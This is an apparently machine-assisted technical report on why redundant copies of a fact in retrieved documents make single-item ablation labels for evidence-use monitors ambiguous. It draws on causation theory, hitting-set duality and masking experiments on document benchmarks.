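# Redundant and overdetermined evidence as a source of ambiguous ground truth

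## What is overdetermined evidence, and why does it make the ground truth ambiguous?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using documents the system looks up, as well as what the model learned in training. Lewis and colleagues described an early version in 2020. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine text and images, mentions that one of RAG's main attractions is that an operator can update the system's knowledge by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

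*MARA* (2026) describes the two stages of this process for documents that mix text, tables and pictures. An encoder ranks the documents by relevance to the question and passes on the top few. A generator, often a model that can read images as well as text, then writes an answer from the question and those documents. An *evidence item* is any unit of this material that an experimenter can remove from the input on its own, such as a passage, a page, a region of an image or the result of a tool call.

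Ranking by relevance tends to retrieve the same fact more than once, because two pages that report the same figure for the same thing are both relevant. Text and visual content may then offer different routes to the same answer, as *Pix2Evidence* (2026) notes. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. The question is about the highest recorded share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Items that each state the needed fact on their own are *copies*, whatever their wording or medium. An answer is *overdetermined* when two or more separate sets of evidence would each have been enough for it, or when the evidence and the model's memory would each have been enough.

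Duplicate evidence is fairly common. Yuan and colleagues used a language model to search whole documents for copies of the facts behind 154 test questions from the benchmark. For 19.5% of the questions, it found a copy outside the place that the benchmark's annotators had marked. In a somewhat larger pool, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides. Two human reviewers rechecked a sample and found that the language model's errors were mostly missed copies, so the true rate is probably higher, perhaps around 30%, though that estimate rests on very few questions. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, a standard keyword search returned both the marked page and a copy in its top five results, so a model answering from those results would receive both.

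### Monitors and the labels that test them

The citations that a retrieval-augmented model gives are a weak guide to where its answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call a citation *correct* if the cited passage entails the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. If a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. A model may also fail to use evidence that it has retrieved. *Loud and Clear* (2026) reports an experiment in which the generator always received the pages that contained the evidence. Giving it more visual tokens, the units into which a model divides an image, raised its accuracy on the same pages, so it had not been using all the evidence in them.

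An *evidence-use monitor* is a tool for judging which evidence an answer relied on. Some monitors use only the model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* monitors use its internal activations or attention. For example, the tool in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) runs a model on the same question with and without the retrieved text and compares its hidden states, the vectors of numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. This is meant to detect whether exposure to the text in training has changed that computation. The paper presents the result as a diagnostic signal, not as a check on the source of any single answer.

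Testing whether a monitor works requires cases with a known right answer. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares several attribution tools, scoring each by how often its top-ranked sentence is the "gold" sentence, the one the dataset gives as the source. These scores are only as reliable as the gold labels. A human reader cannot determine those labels by reading alone, because reading shows whether a sentence supports an answer but not whether the model relied on it.

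Dataset builders therefore change the input and watch what happens to the output. They call the altered version a *counterfactual* input. There are several ways to make one:

- *Editing an image.* *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) starts from questions that the model answers correctly. An editing step removes the relevant finding from the marked region of the X-ray, to see whether the answer changes. A further edit alters only the background, to make sure that the model is not simply reacting to any change at all.
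- *Replacing a fact.* Abbas and colleagues take a value that occurs in both the answer and the passages, swap it for a false one throughout the passages, and ask again. If the model reports the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. They describe the resulting label as "constructed rather than inferred".
- *Removing or masking evidence.* *DocAttriBench* (2026), a dataset of evidence regions in documents, includes a check of how likely the model finds the answer when it can see only the evidence region, when a mask covers that region, and when a mask covers a random region instead.

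The most common design, and the one that takes the least compute, is *single-item ablation*, also called leave-one-out: remove one item, rerun the model, and check whether the answer changes. An *ablation label* records the item as "used" if the answer changes and "unused" if it does not. This works well for a fact that appears in only one place, but runs into difficulty when the fact appears more than once.

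### A worked example

Suppose someone asks how much a plant produced last year, and the retrieval stage returns five items. Item A is a chart that gives the yearly total, 48,000 tonnes. Item B is a sentence that gives the same total. Items C and D are the figures for the two half-years, 22,000 and 26,000 tonnes, which give the total only when added. Item N is a paragraph about the company's canteen. The model correctly answers "48,000 tonnes".

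Write v(S) for the value of a set S of these items: 1 if the model still gives the answer when it sees only S, and 0 if it does not. Assume that the model can add and has no memory of this plant. Then

v(S) = 1 if S contains A, or B, or both C and D; otherwise v(S) = 0.

Single-item ablation starts from the full input, where v = 1, and takes out one item at a time.

| Item removed | Ways of reaching the total that remain | v | Ablation label |
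|---|---|---|---|
| A (chart) | B; C with D | 1 | unused |
| B (sentence) | A; C with D | 1 | unused |
| C (first half-year) | A; B | 1 | unused |
| D (second half-year) | A; B | 1 | unused |
| N (canteen) | A; B; C with D | 1 | unused |

All five items are labeled "unused", so a chart that states the answer outright gets the same label as a paragraph about the canteen. A dataset built this way would imply that the model answered correctly without using any of the items.

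Single-item ablation fails when the relevant items are alternatives, but it works when the answer needs all of them. If the question had been about output per worker, with one item giving the output and another the size of the workforce, removing either would have changed the answer, and ablation would correctly have labelled both as "used".

### Three questions behind the word "used"

The table gives the exact value of all 32 possible subsets, but it is still unclear whether the model used the chart, because "used" can mean at least three different things, which Yuan and colleagues separate.

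*Item necessity* is whether the answer changes when one particular item goes. In the example it does not, for any of the five.

*Fact dependence* is whether the answer changes when every copy of the fact is removed. Here it does, but only if the removal also eliminates every way of deriving the fact. Removing A and B leaves the half-year figures in C and D, so v({C, D, N}) is still 1. The value drops to 0 only when one of those figures is removed too, as in v({D, N}) = 0. Yuan and colleagues would call C and D a combination, not copies, because neither states the total by itself. An experimenter who masked only strict copies would therefore wrongly conclude that the answer did not depend on the documents.

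*Source attribution* means identifying which item produced the answer, or whether the model's memory did. The model may have read the chart, read the sentence, added up the half-years, or combined these. The function v is the same in each case, so it cannot distinguish between them. Yuan and colleagues make the same point about masking. If two regions contain the same fact, covering one, the other or both will not reveal which one the model read.

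The chart, then, is not necessary, but the answer depends on the fact it states, and whether the model drew on the chart is unknown. The canteen paragraph is not necessary either, but it states no part of the fact, and there is no reason to think that the model drew on it. A single column headed "used" cannot record this difference. Labelling the chart "unused" is accurate if everyone reads the label as a statement about item necessity. It is a mistake to infer from the label that the chart, or the documents as a whole, contributed nothing to the answer.

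The mistake is easy to make because the necessity reading is so natural. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which trains models to report what influenced their answers, derives its labels of influence from how a model answers counterfactual inputs. In one comparison condition, an untrained model is instructed to name a piece of information only if the answer would change without it. This rule is clear, and it is probably the right one for a lone hint in a prompt. But in the plant example, a model that applied it perfectly to each item separately would name no source.

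### The same problem in law and philosophy

Lawyers faced this problem long before anyone ablated a prompt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test for whether an act in fact caused a harm is the *but-for* test, under which the defendant's act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this standard to employment discrimination in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). In a passage quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*, Justice Gorsuch wrote that a court applying the test must "change one thing at a time" and see whether the result changes, which is also how single-item ablation works.

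The but-for test also breaks down when either of two causes would have been enough. Justice Owen (1927) considered two fires in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* Sparks from a railway's locomotive had set one, and the origin of the other was unknown. The fires joined 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property and destroyed it, and either alone would have done the same. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss. The Wisconsin court held the railway responsible for all of it, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each blame the other and both escape liability. That argument is about fairness between the parties and has no obvious counterpart for charts and sentences. But the structure of the case does carry over, as does the court's readiness to drop a test under which two sufficient causes both count as irrelevant.

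The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one repair, which is to look at the outcome in finer detail. A court can ask whether the house would have burned down exactly when, where and how it did, and with one fire missing it probably would not have. For a model, we can similarly use a graded v(S), such as the log-probability of the answer, instead of 1 or 0. Removing the chart might slightly lower that probability even though the answer stays the same. But the entry also gives the objection that with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. Deleting the canteen paragraph will probably shift the log-probability a little too, so somebody has to choose a threshold, and that choice decides which items count as used.

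In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts trace to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Formally, F is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y, "F and X, or else Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither F nor X is sufficient by itself.

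Item C fits this definition exactly. Let F be the first half-year figure, X the second, and Y "A or B". The model gives the answer if and only if it has A, B, or both C and D, and neither half-year figure is enough alone. The chart and the sentence are each sufficient, so they fall outside the strict definition, but Mackie's wider phrase, "at least an INUS condition", covers them, though not the canteen paragraph.

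The definition therefore makes a distinction that ablation labels do not, but it does not identify what caused the answer. On Mackie's account, the statement that F caused P often also implies that no rival sufficient condition was present on the occasion. The fire experts check for this when they rule out the stove. In the plant example, this further claim is false for every item, because the chart and the sentence are rivals to each other and both are rivals to the half-year figures. Mackie does allow for special cases in which a cause is neither necessary nor nonredundant.

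Another of Mackie's cases shows that removing one item can still work despite redundancy if the redundant items all depend on it. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured during a cricket match. He cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either of these alone would have lost the match, but the injury was necessary for the defeat because it caused both. Similarly, if the chart, the sentence and the half-year figures all referred to the plant by a code number, and one other page gave the code, removing that page would change the answer and single-item ablation would detect it.

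Legal theorists use a test similar to Mackie's idea, called the NESS test, which defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Each of the two fires passes because it is a necessary element of its own sufficient set. The test also works when any two of three factors are enough, where again removing any single factor makes no difference. In the plant example, A, B, C and D pass and N does not, so a natural next step is to find the sets that are sufficient only with all their elements.

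Passing the test in this form shows only that an item could have contributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the joined fires with a case in which one fire burns the house down shortly before the second arrives. Here only the first fire is the cause. The NESS test gives this result only if it takes timing into account, because the house was already gone when the second fire arrived. The values of v(S) record whether the model gives its answer from a given set of items, but not which item it reached first.

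## Which sets of evidence are enough, and how are they found?

The first step in applying the NESS test to the plant example is to list the sets of items that are enough for the answer and contain no unneeded items. A set S is a *minimal sufficient set* if v(S) = 1 and v(T) = 0 for every smaller set T within S. The minimal sufficient sets in the example are {A}, {B} and {C, D}. The chart and the canteen paragraph together, {A, N}, are also enough, but not minimal, because the chart is enough alone.

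A minimal set can be larger than another sufficient set. {C, D} has two members and {A} has only one, but {C, D} is still minimal because neither half-year figure is enough without the other. This distinction matters when people label evidence with tools built for another purpose. *Less is More* (2025), which trims retrieved text so that a model has less to read, looks for the smallest set of sentences from which the model still gives the correct answer. That is a sensible way to save compute, since the model needs only one sufficient set, but as a way of labeling evidence it would keep either the chart or the sentence and drop everything else.

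A *minimal breaking set* is a set of evidence whose removal from the full input changes v from 1 to 0, while removing only some of its members leaves v at 1. The plant example has two such sets, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. Each contains the chart, the sentence and one of the half-year figures.

Single-item ablation can only find breaking sets with one member, and there are none here. Removing pairs finds none either, because the total can still be worked out without any one of the ten possible pairs. Removing a triple changes the answer for only two of the ten possible triples.

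### How sufficient sets and breaking sets are related

Suppose v is *monotone*, meaning that if a set S is enough, S plus any other items is also enough. Removing a set B then leaves enough evidence exactly when at least one minimal sufficient set remains intact. So B breaks the answer exactly when it contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Such a set is called a *hitting set*, and the minimal breaking sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets.

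In the plant example, a hitting set must contain A, B and at least one of C and D, so the minimal hitting sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. The relation also works in reverse. The minimal sets that hit both {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are {A}, {B} and {C, D}.

Removing one item therefore changes the answer only if that item belongs to every minimal sufficient set. So if two sufficient sets have no item in common, every item in the input will look unused.

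Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved this duality for classifier explanations, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

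The running example from Ignatiev and colleagues shows how easy it is to miss a redundant explanation. A small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for anything long, and "read" for a short text if the thread is new or the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation, but {short, known author} guarantees the same prediction. Both explanations follow from the duality. Changing the length alone flips the prediction, as does changing the thread and the author together, and the minimal hitting sets of these two are {length, thread} and {length, author}. If specialists can overlook a redundant explanation in a tree with four features, someone reading ten retrieved pages probably will too.

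An abductive explanation must hold whatever values the other features take, so it is always monotonic: fixing more features can never undo it. A sufficient set of evidence is judged by v(S), which covers only the case where the other items are absent, so monotonicity is an assumption about the model's behavior that needs to be checked. Applying the stricter definition to retrieved documents would mean asking whether the chart guarantees the answer whatever the other pages contain, including a false total, and few items would pass that test.

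Where the duality holds, computing contrastive examples and then their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but modern solvers manage it in practice. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a review, reports that later work uses the duality to list explanations one after another, which is what a dataset of redundant evidence would need.

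### Backward selection and what it misses

With five items, an experimenter can test all 32 subsets, but ten items have 1,024, and each requires a run of the model. The number of minimal sufficient sets can also be large. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, derive an upper bound from Sperner's theorem, which limits how many sets there can be if none contains another. For n items, the bound is the number of ways to choose half of them, or 252 for ten items. A classifier that checks whether at least half of an image's pixels are green reaches this bound when the whole image is green. Retrieved evidence will rarely come close to the bound, since the answer would have to follow from any five of ten items but not from any four.

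Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, propose a cheaper search. They call a minimal set of features that is enough for a model's decision a *sufficient input subset*. A set passes if the model's score stays at or above a threshold τ when a neutral value, such as the feature's average, replaces everything outside the set. The search has three steps:

1. Start with all the items. Try masking each one separately, then permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the score least. Repeat with the remaining items until none are left, and record the order.
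2. Go back to the fully masked input and restore items in reverse order, starting with the last one masked. Stop as soon as the score reaches τ. The restored items are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat the first two steps on the other items. Stop when those items together no longer reach τ.

In the plant example, suppose the search breaks ties alphabetically. It masks A, because B, C and D still give the total, and then B, because C and D still do. Masking C or D would now lose the answer, so it masks N next, followed by C and then D. Restoring D alone does not recover the answer, but restoring C as well does, so the first subset is {C, D}. With C and D removed, the search finds {B} and then {A}. It stops when only the canteen paragraph is left, having found all three minimal sufficient sets, starting with the largest.

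Working backward helps when items depend on each other, because a search that started from nothing and added one item at a time would gain nothing from adding C or D alone. Carter and colleagues also keep masking after the score drops below τ, because the score sometimes recovers as they mask more features. For ten items, one pass takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs of the model, and finding k subsets of p features takes on the order of p²k runs.

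They prove that dropping any single member of a subset takes v below the threshold. This is weaker than full minimality, because dropping two members might still leave enough if v is not monotone. They also prove that masking all the subsets together changes the decision, unless the subsets cover the whole input. The union of the subsets is then what this report calls a breaking set, though usually not a minimal one. For the plant, this union is {A, B, C, D}.

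The method's main limitation is that its third step only allows subsets with no members in common. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) illustrates this with a made-up model that scores what a beer review says about taste. The review is "Tastes good, refreshing." Either adjective produces the same positive score, but only if "Tastes" is there to show what it describes, so the minimal sufficient sets are {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. If backward selection finds {"Tastes", "good"} first, it masks both words. "Refreshing" can't produce the score without "Tastes", so the search stops with only one set.

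Retrieved documents have the same structure when two copies depend on a third page, as in the earlier case of the code number. The search would return the third page with one of the copies, and the other copy would look irrelevant. The duality helps here too, because the breaking sets for the beer review are {"Tastes"} and {"good", "refreshing"}, and the second shows that the adjectives are alternatives. Another remedy is to restore the full input, remove one member of the set already found, and search again. If v is monotone, every other minimal sufficient set lacks at least one member of the first, so repeating this for each member of each new set eventually finds them all. The number of searches can grow very quickly but should be manageable for a handful of passages.

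Human annotation can't easily replace the search either. Carter and colleagues used beer reviews in which a person had marked the sentences about aroma. When they gave a neural network only those sentences, its score often fell well short of its score on the full review, so the marked sentences, though relevant, were often not enough for that network.

### Counting sufficient regions in images

Most of the evidence on how often an input has multiple sufficient sets comes from image classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes how its research group came across the problem while building a tool to highlight the part of an image that mattered most to a network. For some images, a small patch was enough for the network to recognize the object, yet removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence.

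Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, then searched for such patches systematically. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid and blurred or blacked out most of the squares. A set of squares counted as sufficient if the network's confidence with only those squares visible was at least 90% of its confidence on the full image. The grid has 2⁴⁹ subsets, too many to test, so they used a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of promising sets, tries adding squares to each, and carries the highest-scoring results into the next round. They arranged the resulting sets into "structured attention graphs", which show how confidence falls as squares are removed from each set. For about 80% of the images, ten squares (roughly a fifth of the picture) or fewer were enough.

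Chockler and colleagues object that this rule can accept a region even when the network ranks another label first. Their tool, MULTEX, requires the original label to rank first. Instead of using the fixed grid, it moves a circular "searchlight" over the image, then trims what the circle reveals. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applied the beam search to 13 networks and allowed the regions to overlap.

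| Study | Network | Condition for "enough" | Overlap allowed | Sufficient regions found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues | VGG | 90% of full confidence | none | 1.87 on average |
| Shitole and colleagues | VGG | 90% of full confidence | one square | 4.51 on average |
| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | top label, 90% of full confidence | none | two or more in 48% of images |
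| Chockler and colleagues | ResNet50 | top label, any confidence | none | two or more in 92% of images |
| Jiang and colleagues | 13 networks | 90% of full confidence | unrestricted | 6.8 to 12.6 on average, depending on the network |

The averages from Shitole and colleagues need some caution. They report that two was the most common number of non-overlapping regions, but also that 79% of images had only one, which cannot both be right. When Chockler and colleagues ran the same method on 3,923 ImageNet images with a different network, it found two or more regions in 30% of them, while MULTEX found two or more in 48%. The counts therefore depend partly on the search method. They also depend heavily on the threshold for what counts as enough, as the two MULTEX rows show, so a count means little unless the threshold is given with it.

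Which sets are sufficient also depends on the network. Jiang and colleagues found that most convolutional networks had many small sufficient sets, so any of several details was enough, while most transformers had fewer and larger ones. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that two current architectures often relied on different regions of the same image, even though the selected regions preserved each network's output about equally well. Carter and colleagues found that, in text, the words that were enough for one network were typically not enough for another. A list of sufficient sets therefore describes a document and a model together, and dataset builders cannot assume that it holds for a different model.

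All of these networks choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models write free text about an image, which makes them closer to systems that answer questions from retrieved pages. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for these models called EAGLE and tests it on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. EAGLE splits the image into small regions and gives each set of regions two scores. The first is the probability of the answer when the model sees only those regions, and the second is 1 minus the probability of the answer when it sees only the rest of the image. A greedy search repeatedly adds the region that most raises the sum of the two scores, so ordering n regions requires scoring n(n + 1)/2 sets. This took about 3 to 13 minutes per example.

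In terms of v, EAGLE's objective is F(S) = v(S) + 1 − v(I \ S). In the plant example, the chart alone scores F({A}) = 1 + 0 = 1. Adding the sentence leaves the score unchanged, with F({A, B}) = 1, and so does adding the canteen paragraph instead. The score rises to 2 only when the set is sufficient and removing it breaks the answer, as with {A, B, C}. Chen and colleagues interpret small increases late in the ordering as a sign that a region adds little. On that reading, the second copy of a fact would look as unimportant as the canteen paragraph, unless small differences in probability separated them. EAGLE's single ordering can help find one good region, but it does not list the alternatives.

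Where a search begins also matters. Shitole and colleagues start from a heatmap of squares that seem important. For vision-language models, attention can be a poor starting point. *AIM-CoT* (2025) gives the example of a question about which restaurant served the meal in a photograph. The restaurant's name appears in a small area on the rim of a bowl. None of the three sets of regions with the most attention included the name, but when regions were ranked by how much information each added, the third contained most of it.

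### When extra evidence spoils the answer

The duality and the stronger guarantees of these searches assume that a sufficient set of evidence stays sufficient when more evidence is added. Image classifiers violate this assumption. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a network labels "ladybug" when given either the whole image or a small set of its pixels. Adding a few more pixels to that set (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to a young newt. Chen and colleagues note that in vision-language models, too, the probability of an answer may rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible.

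When the evidence is text, the obvious danger is that one document contradicts another. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) lists factual conflict among the defects that can lead a generator to a wrong answer even when every retrieved document is relevant.

A variation on the plant example shows how this affects the labels. Suppose the input holds only the chart A, the sentence B and an outdated page E, which gives the total as 45,000 tonnes. The model reports whichever figure more items support, and the outdated figure if there is a tie. Removing A leaves B and E tied, so the answer changes, and the same happens with B. Single-item ablation therefore now labels both copies "used", although neither copy has changed. Removing E along with A brings the correct answer back. These results conflict with the duality, which predicts that only removing both A and B will break the answer,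 because {A} and {B} are each still sufficient alone.

Kelly and Chockler avoid this problem with a stricter definition, under which a set is sufficient only if the model's answer stays the same whichever of the other pixels are visible. They prove that every such set shares a member with every breaking set, whether or not the classifier is monotone. In the example, {A} and {B} each fail the stricter test because adding E changes the model's answer, but {A, B} passes. Its minimal hitting sets are {A} and {B}, which are the breaking sets, so the duality holds again.

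The stricter test takes many runs, since checking a single item out of ten means testing it with all 512 combinations of the other nine. A probabilistic version takes fewer. Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, define a set as sufficient if the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability δ when the other features take random values. For retrieved documents, an experimenter could likewise test each candidate set alongside random selections of the other items. This would miss rare bad combinations but catch a page like E, which spoils the answer in half the cases where it should be harmless.

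### When masking creates a false sufficient set

A sufficiency test hides most of the input, so what remains may look unlike anything in the model's training data. The sufficient regions that MULTEX found covered about 8% of the image on average. Chockler and colleagues defend masking by arguing that real photographs often contain partly hidden objects, and that covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels of its eye. They are right about the pixels, but that does not show that a network will produce sensible outputs when about 92% of the image is blank.

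One of Chockler and colleagues' examples is hard to interpret for this reason. A network labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two regions that include part of the racket are each enough to produce this label, but so is a piece of the player's shorts, with slightly higher confidence. Chockler and colleagues treat this as an error in the network that a single explanation would have hidden. That may be right, since shorts and rackets presumably appear together in many training images. But the network may use the shorts only when everything else is missing, in which case they played no part in its response to the full photograph.

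Camburu's made-up taste model shows how a false sufficient set can arise even when the model's rule is fully known. The rule attaches each adjective to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", only the first "amazing" is about taste. But if masking hides "smell", the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes", and that pair produces the same score. The search then reports it as a second sufficient set, although it does not reflect how the model scored the full review.

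A retrieved passage could mislead in the same way. Suppose a paragraph from a report on a sister plant happens to give the same total, 48,000 tonnes, and the plant's name appears only in the heading on another page. Given the paragraph alone, the model may answer as if it were about the plant in the question, and the test would then record an irrelevant paragraph as a copy.

The result also depends on how an experimenter hides material. Carter and colleagues found that masking with zeros affected predictions more than masking with average values, which suggests that the zeros carried information of their own. This risk is lower for passages, because an experimenter can delete them outright and a prompt with two passages looks as normal as one with ten. It is higher for regions of a page or image, where something has to fill the gap. Bassan and colleagues instead train the model on masked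 inputs, so that it learns to give the same prediction from the features it selects as its explanation. This made the explanations more reliable than those from a standard method applied after training, but it produces a new model, so it cannot show which sets were sufficient for an existing one.

Masking can also make real evidence look inadequate. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) tested vision-language models on only the regions that contained the answer. Those regions were often not enough, because the background and surrounding objects helped the model interpret them. A bar cropped from a chart, without its axis or title, would presumably not be enough for the same reason.

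The same paper shows why a search should test the empty set first. In some conditions the relevant part of the image arrived late, and 39.3% of correct answers came before it did. Counting only the answers that came after the required evidence lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 27.0%. If a model can answer correctly without evidence, from memory or by guessing, then v(∅) = 1 and the empty set is the only minimal sufficient set. No set can share an item with the empty set, so under monotonicity there is no breaking set, and removing every page would leave the answer unchanged.

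## What happens when one copy is removed, and when all are?

Backward selection has to determine which items can replace each other. If someone has already marked the items that state the same fact, two more runs are enough, one with a single copy removed and one with all copies removed. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) describes an early version of this idea, which scores each cluster of equivalent evidence, rather than each item, by how much the answer changes when the cluster is removed.

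Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal on long PDFs with four models. First they had to find the copies.

### How many questions have copies

They start from the *fact unit*, a single fact that the answer requires. A question that looks up one figure has one fact unit, and a question about a ratio has two. For each unit, the annotator searched the document for every region that supports it and sorted the regions into types:

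- A *strict copy* gives the same value for the same thing, as "92%" and "fully 92%" do.
- A *loose copy* supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33%.
- Regions with *joint support* establish the fact only together, like the two half-year figures for the plant.

Whether a loose copy can replace the original depends on the question. "About a third" may be enough to tell which of two shares is larger, but not to report a share as 33%. The 19.5% rate for MMLongBench-Doc counts only strict copies outside the marked, or *gold*, evidence, and including loose copies raises it to 22.7%.

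The audit also covered MMDocRAG, a benchmark that gives a model 15 candidate quotes per question, some of them images, and scores which ones it cites. In 28.1% of the questions, a quote outside the gold list supplied a needed fact by itself. The gold list often contains duplicates too, and when those are counted, 52% of the questions had a fact supported by at least two quotes. The 52% figure is more relevant to single-item ablation, because a model can still answer from a second copy whether or not the annotators marked it.

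Copies are most common in documents that summarize or restate their own contents. More than half of the questions about financial reports had a copy, typically because the same figure appears in several statements or in a table of selected data. The rate was 28% for research reports and 26% for academic papers. Of the 30 MMLongBench-Doc test questions with a copy, 16 had one in a different medium, which comparing only text with text would miss. Most often, this copy was a sentence that restates a value from a chart.

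Redundancy can be higher still when a system searches several kinds of source at once. *CompMix* (2023), a benchmark for such systems, reports that the retrieved evidence contained the answer in two of four sources for about 17% of questions, in three for 34%, and in all four for 20%. Together, about 71% of questions had the answer in at least two sources, but this counts any item that contains the answer, even if it doesn't state the fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that a number like "41%" can recur in a document with unrelated meanings.

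Claude, a language model, annotated both benchmarks for the audit, following a written protocol. It searched each document's text for strings and numbers, read the surrounding passages, and looked at page images when needed. Two people then re-annotated 30 questions from each benchmark without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found a copy in 15 of the 30 questions from each benchmark. The reviewers confirmed all 15 of these labels for MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 for MMDocRAG, and judged the other two to be loose copies. In each benchmark, both reviewers also found a copy in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labeled copy-free.

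The correction is simple. If r is Claude's rate, c the share of its positive labels that the reviewers confirmed, and m the share of its negative labels where they found a copy, the corrected rate is

rc + (1 − r)m.

For MMLongBench-Doc this is 0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 0.133 = 0.302, and for MMDocRAG it is 0.339. Averaging over the reviewers, instead of requiring both to find the copy, gives 33% and 36%. "About a third" is a fair but uncertain summary, because the miss rate m was estimated from 15 questions and its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%. That uncertainty alone means the MMLongBench-Doc rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%.

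### Masking the gold region, then every copy

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 157 fact units from MMLongBench-Doc whose locations they could mark on the page. Of these, 59 had copies. The other 98 served as controls because a text search found their key number or phrase only in the gold region. The main test excluded three of the 59 because their copy was on the same page as the gold region, leaving 56.

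Each input had six pages: the gold page, the page with the copy if there was one, and distractors that a keyword search ranked highly. Only the masks changed across conditions. Gray boxes covered the gold region, the copies, both, or random lines with the same total area. Three models read images of the pages, and a fourth read the text, with a placeholder replacing the masked lines.

The results below cover only questions with copies that the model answered correctly when nothing was masked.

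| Model | Correct with no mask | Still correct, gold region masked | Still correct, every annotated copy masked | Lost only when every copy was masked (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 (86%) | 9 (31%) | 16, or 55% (37–75%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 (77%) | 8 (31%) | 12, or 46% (27–67%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) | 13, or 41% (23–59%) |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 19 (76%) | 5 (20%) | 14, or 56% (38–76%) |

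The last column shows the main result: 41–56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the gold region was masked but failed once every annotated copy was removed. Masking the gold region alone would suggest that these answers did not depend on it. On the controls, where the gold region was supposed to be the only source, just 11–33% of correct answers stayed correct when it was masked.

In every row, the last column equals the difference between the two before it, so no answer that failed under the gold mask became correct again when the other copies were masked too. Extra evidence can in principle spoil an answer, which would violate monotonicity, but that did not happen at this step for any of the four models.

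The random masks, which test whether gray boxes disrupt a model regardless of what they cover, changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers. Yuan and colleagues also read all 16 of the Qwen2.5-VL answers in the last column and found that each was wrong under the full mask, not a scoring error. One changed from 92 to 72. The prompt told the model to reply "Not answerable" if the document did not contain the answer, but it did so for only 5 of the 98 masked controls. Counting only these replies would therefore miss most of the effect.

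Two of the models failed a validity check that Yuan and colleagues set before running anything. Masking would count as effective for a model only if at most 20% of its correct answers on the controls stayed correct under the gold mask, excluding controls the model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) and the text model (11.6%) passed. InternVL3 (20.4%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%) did not, so the experiment is not validated for them.

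In 8 of InternVL3's 11 surviving controls and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19, the fact was still somewhere in the input, which explains most of the failure. Another page restated it, a picture showed it, or the model could work it out from what remained. The search that selected the controls used text, so it missed copies of the kind the experiment was about. These answers survive both masks, so they cannot inflate the last column. If anything, the values in that column are too small, because some facts also remained in the input for the questions with copies.

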